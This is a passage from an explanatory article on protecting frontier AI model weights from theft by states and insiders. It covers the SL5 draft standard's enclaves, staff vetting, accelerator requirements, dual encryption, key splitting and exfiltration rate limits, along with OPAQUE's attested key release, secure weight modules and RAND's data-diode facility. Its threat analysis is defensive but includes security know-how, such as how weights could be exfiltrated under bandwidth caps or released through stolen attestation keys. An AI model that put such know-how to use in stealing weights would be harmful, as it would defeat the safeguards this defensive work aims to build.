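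Someone also has to check that the controls work. *AI Security Priorities* says that companies and regulators lack practical ways to verify that a company meets RAND's security levels or similar frameworks, and that companies may optimise for the audit. It recommends that auditors test the systems as well as the documentation. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, as the paper discloses. But Juniper's case supports the recommendation, because an accredited laboratory certified the company's firewalls even though they contained a random number generator that never ran.

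### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses OC5 attackers, the strongest on RAND's scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote this preliminary draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap for reaching SL5 as another of the group's main products.

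The draft is mainly for a company whose models can almost do AI research without human help. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more to the company for its own research than as a product to sell. The company could then keep it on a network with no internet connection, which would be impossible for a public chatbot.

Within that network, the weights stay in a smaller isolated network called a Weight Enclave. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there, and engineers can't write and try out code inside it. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave with limited privileges. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

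The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have interlocking doors and no wireless devices, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielded racks cut the power of radio emissions from the enclave's computers by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The shielding matters most for keys, which are small enough to leak through these emissions.

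The draft divides staff into five tiers according to their access. The company would interview people in the top two tiers and their references, and would screen everyone in the top tier again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents, and say it may need government help.

The most ambitious requirements concern AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips. An accelerator must be able to block the server's main processor from accessing the accelerator's memory, encrypt data it sends to other accelerators, and resist physical tampering. Current products do not fully meet these requirements. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory, so an attack like TEE.fail could undermine that protection.

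### Why the slowest measures come first

Chip makers have to include these security features before they send a design to the factory. An AI company that waits until the chips are on sale can choose only among the features those chips already have. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change software and procedures, but not to design a chip or put up a shielded building. The first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years.

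As a result, the draft leaves out much of what failed in the earlier cases. Its only control on identification covers accelerators, so it doesn't say how an identity service should issue tokens or how other services should check them. A company that followed only this draft could have excellent physical security and still make the mistakes Microsoft made in 2023. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build later versions on existing government rules for classified systems.

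| Way of undermining access control | Main protection in the SL5 draft | What could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption or authentication flaws | Two encryption devices from different suppliers between sites | A standard that both suppliers use |
| Intentional backdoors | Varied suppliers, inspection of hardware, no outside connection | A backdoor in the accelerator itself |
| Code vulnerabilities | Only necessary software, tested and signed | A mistake that the tests miss |
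| Stolen secret material | Keys in protected hardware, approval by two people | The chip maker's signing key |

The two encryption devices work in series, so traffic between sites is encrypted twice. An attacker who finds a bug in one supplier's device still has to break the other. The second layer would have protected a company that used one of Juniper's backdoored firewalls. But if both devices generated random numbers with Dual EC and the NSA's constants, someone who knew d could break the outer layer and then the inner one the same way. Before buying, a company has to check that the two products also use different generators and, ideally, different software libraries.

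The draft mentions that equipment the NSA has certified for government use may be preferable if a company can get it. This equipment would probably protect better against states other than the United States, but after Dual EC, a company outside the United States might reasonably hesitate to rely on it alone.

A stolen firmware key is harder to defend against. The accelerators accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so someone with the manufacturer's signing key could change the firmware. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker who can do this can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. If the chip also required a signature from the AI company, the attacker would need both keys, but the manufacturer would have to build this check into the hardware.

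The enclave has no internet connection, which makes all four kinds of attack harder to use. An outside attacker could not send commands to a backdoored copy of XZ inside it, but an insider could. This is one reason the draft puts so much emphasis on staff.

### Approval by several people

A company can require two people to approve any export of the weights or any change to the rules for releasing keys, so that one bribed or careless employee can't do either alone. Under the SL5 draft, at least one of the people who approve an operation on the weights must belong to the highest staff tier.

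The protection depends on how the system recognises the two people. If both approve by logging in through the same identity service, an attacker with that service's signing key can forge a token for each of them. The approval software may also have a bug that counts one person twice, much as Vault counted different spellings of one username separately. It is safer if each person signs the request with a key on their own device and the key management service checks both signatures itself.

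Approval is also too slow for routine work, so a company will probably require it only for unusual requests. The forged request for a nightly checkpoint in the earlier example would look routine, so a person might never review it.

### Keys in several parts

Thiergart and colleagues also allow a company to enforce approval by splitting a key among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets any two of three holders rebuild a key, while one holder alone learns nothing about it.

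Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random number, here 3. It multiplies each holder's number by 3, adds 7, and gives the holder the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Holder | Calculation | Part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, leaving 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, leaving 5 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the key by comparing their parts, 10 and 2. The random number must be 3, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves 2 when divided by 11. Subtracting 3 from holder 1's part gives the key, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the key plus some random number leaves 10, so the key could be any number from 0 to 10.

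If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of stealing each part, and the chances are independent, the chance of stealing at least two of the three is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. If all three holders keep their parts on computers with the same flaw, the chance is close to 10 percent again, so the company could give the parts to different departments and store them on different kinds of device.

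Splitting a key protects it only while it is in parts. Once two holders rebuild it on a server, an intruder on that server can copy it. Some systems avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place. Neither method helps if the key was predictable, because an attacker who calculated a data key from a Dual EC output wouldn't need anyone's part.

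### How long two terabytes take to leave

A limit on how fast data can leave still works after an attacker has defeated every other check. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting. They haven't chosen a speed, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how much useful output it has to send.

A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long an attacker would need to send it out at two possible speed limits. The last column assumes that the attacker uses a tenth of the connection's capacity, to hide among normal traffic.

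| Limit | Using the whole connection | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours | About 18 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days | About 5 years |

At the higher limit, an attacker could finish over a weekend. At the lower one, security staff would have half a year to notice, and the company might have a better model by then. An attacker could cut that half year to about 46 days by rounding each 16-bit weight to four bits, which would make the file a quarter of the size but usually lower the model's quality somewhat.

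One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words a second, or 400 conversations at 50 words a second each, which may be plenty for a research team. A public chatbot writing to a million people at the same speed would need 2.4 gigabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the whole weight file in under two hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

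The limit does almost nothing to protect a 32-byte data key, so every copy of the encrypted weights, including backups, has to stay behind the limit too. The draft makes an exception for large transfers between enclaves, which have to travel on encrypted drives. Anyone who stole a drive would have the entire ciphertext and need only the key, so these transfers are a good place to use a split key.

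### The Weight Custody Manifest

The SL5 draft assumes that the AI company controls the building. But some customers want to run a model on their own servers, for example to keep their data within the country. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, has published an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's server meets conditions that the model's developer has signed.

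The server first asks a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge. The server's processor then signs an attestation report that ties together the challenge, a hash of the running software and a temporary public key. The developer can also require a report from the GPU. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates are valid and unrevoked, and that the report is fresh. If every check passes, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.

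| What an attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sending an old report | The challenge doesn't match |
| Running altered software | The hash doesn't match |
| Copying the decryption key on its way to the server | The attacker can't decrypt it without the server's private key |
| Using a certificate that someone has revoked | The broker refuses |
| Signing a false report with a stolen attestation key | The broker sends the decryption key |

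OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the chip or from someone who had extracted the chip's key. The TEE.fail researchers extracted such a key. The broker can refuse a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft and revokes the certificate. DDRop could cause the same failure without a stolen key.

This limit is particularly serious here because the customer owns the server. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer", but a dishonest customer has the time and privacy to install an interposer. A list of approved processors wouldn't help, because the customer's own processor would be on it. The developer can withdraw access later, but the customer would keep any weights they had already copied.

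The public tests provide little evidence about such attacks. Their 91 checks cover the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs show that the protocol works on real hardware when it isn't under attack.

The standard would still be better than a contract alone. It would stop a customer from casually copying the model to another machine and protect the encrypted file if an outsider stole it. A developer that fears a determined customer should keep its best models on its own servers.

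### Hardware that never releases the weights

Whatever performs a model's calculations needs full access to the weights, as Anthropic explains in a joint paper on confidential inference. In a TEE, ordinary software performs them. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a separate device, a secure weight module, that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. Other computers could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

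The module would have no operating system or drivers and couldn't run general programs. This would remove many of the weaknesses in the earlier cases. The XZ backdoor would have no login server to infect, and a host couldn't reroute the module's memory as Fabricked does. A forged token might let an attacker query the model, but it couldn't make the module return a checkpoint. The design might also be simple enough for engineers to mathematically prove parts of it correct, which is probably impractical for a modern processor with billions of transistors.

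The company would still have to trust the people who design and manufacture the module. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later protection. If a separate cluster trains the model, an attacker could also steal the readable weights from its servers before anyone loads them into the module.

Even a model's answers reveal something about its weights. A model writes by scoring every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and then choosing one. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries and each score has 16 bits, returning all the scores takes 1.6 million bits per step, while returning only the choice takes about 17. An attacker who gets the scores therefore has far more data for reconstructing or imitating the model.

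The module could return only the few most likely choices, add a little random noise, or refuse suspicious series of questions. Each measure also makes the answers less useful to honest users. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely perform, and *AI Security Priorities* says no comparable research exists for AI models. Until such research exists, a secure weight module would prevent an attacker from copying the file but might not prevent them from slowly building a similar model.

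### Narrow interfaces without new hardware

A company can use the same principle now by giving programs less access to the weights. In the earlier example, a testing program downloaded every checkpoint. The company could instead run the tests on a server next to the weights and let the program request only the results. An attacker who forged a token in the program's name would then get only test scores. The server would still need access to the weights, but the company would have one small service to protect instead of every program that uses a checkpoint.

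RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies this idea to a whole building. Its design for an SL5 facility divides the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An attacker who sends malicious data through an incoming link can't use that link to take the weights out. The facility still needs an outgoing link for the model's answers, so the company has to limit and check what passes through it.

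RAND says that companies can build these facilities today with proven technology, but Thiergart and colleagues say accelerators still lack features that SL5 requires. One likely reason is that RAND's facility is easier to secure, because it only runs finished models, with fixed software and few connections, while the SL5 draft also covers training and research. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses.

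### What developers have promised

Public commitments are much less specific than these proposals. *AI Security Priorities* reports that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators and that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. It also cites safety policies that require stronger security for models at or above AI Safety Level 4 on Anthropic's scale, "possibly including confidential computing", which leaves a company free to choose something else.

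Microsoft and OpenAI are developing confidential systems for running models on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's cloud. Most such projects cover finished models, although training checkpoints can be just as valuable to a thief.

Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues state that this doesn't mean the contributors endorse everything in it, and it doesn't bind their employers. None of the commitments above gives a date for reaching SL3 or SL5.

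### Is it worth the cost?

The strictest measures could slow a company's research, because engineers who work directly with the weights would have to wait for someone to test and sign each change to their code. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting researchers run faster experiments on less sensitive models outside the enclave. This will help a team that mainly needs a model's answers much more than one that studies or modifies the weights.

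Training across several sites is a bigger problem, because the computers have to exchange huge amounts of data and the draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. The draft suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives, but calls the idea speculative. It says the ban would be reconsidered if someone showed that long-distance encrypted links could withstand attacks by a state. As long as the ban remains, a company that needs several sites to train its largest model would have to give up that model or fail to meet this part of the standard.

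The full cost is unknown. The SL5 draft contains no cost estimate, and *AI Security Priorities* says companies still need better measurements of how much confidential computing slows a model down. The experts who ranked priorities for that paper put confidential computing fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounted for the effort required and how much others were already doing. Security standards came seventh on that list. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, so the exact positions mean little, but the result fits the obvious view that new hardware is valuable and difficult.

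A company can compare the cost of a security measure with the loss it prevents. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and a measure cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, the measure is worth up to $40 million a year. Other people would also suffer if a thief removed the model's safeguards and released the model, but the company has little financial reason to count that harm. That gap is the best argument for public money, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments and companies invest jointly in protections that no single company could justify commercially.

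Another objection is that a company may never build a model valuable enough to need SL5. The Task Force responds that companies should prepare early without adopting the whole standard. A company can ask a chip maker for better memory isolation at little expense while the chip is still being designed, and decide about the shielded building later. But a chip maker will probably add expensive features only if enough customers ask for them, so one cautious company may not be able to get them by itself.
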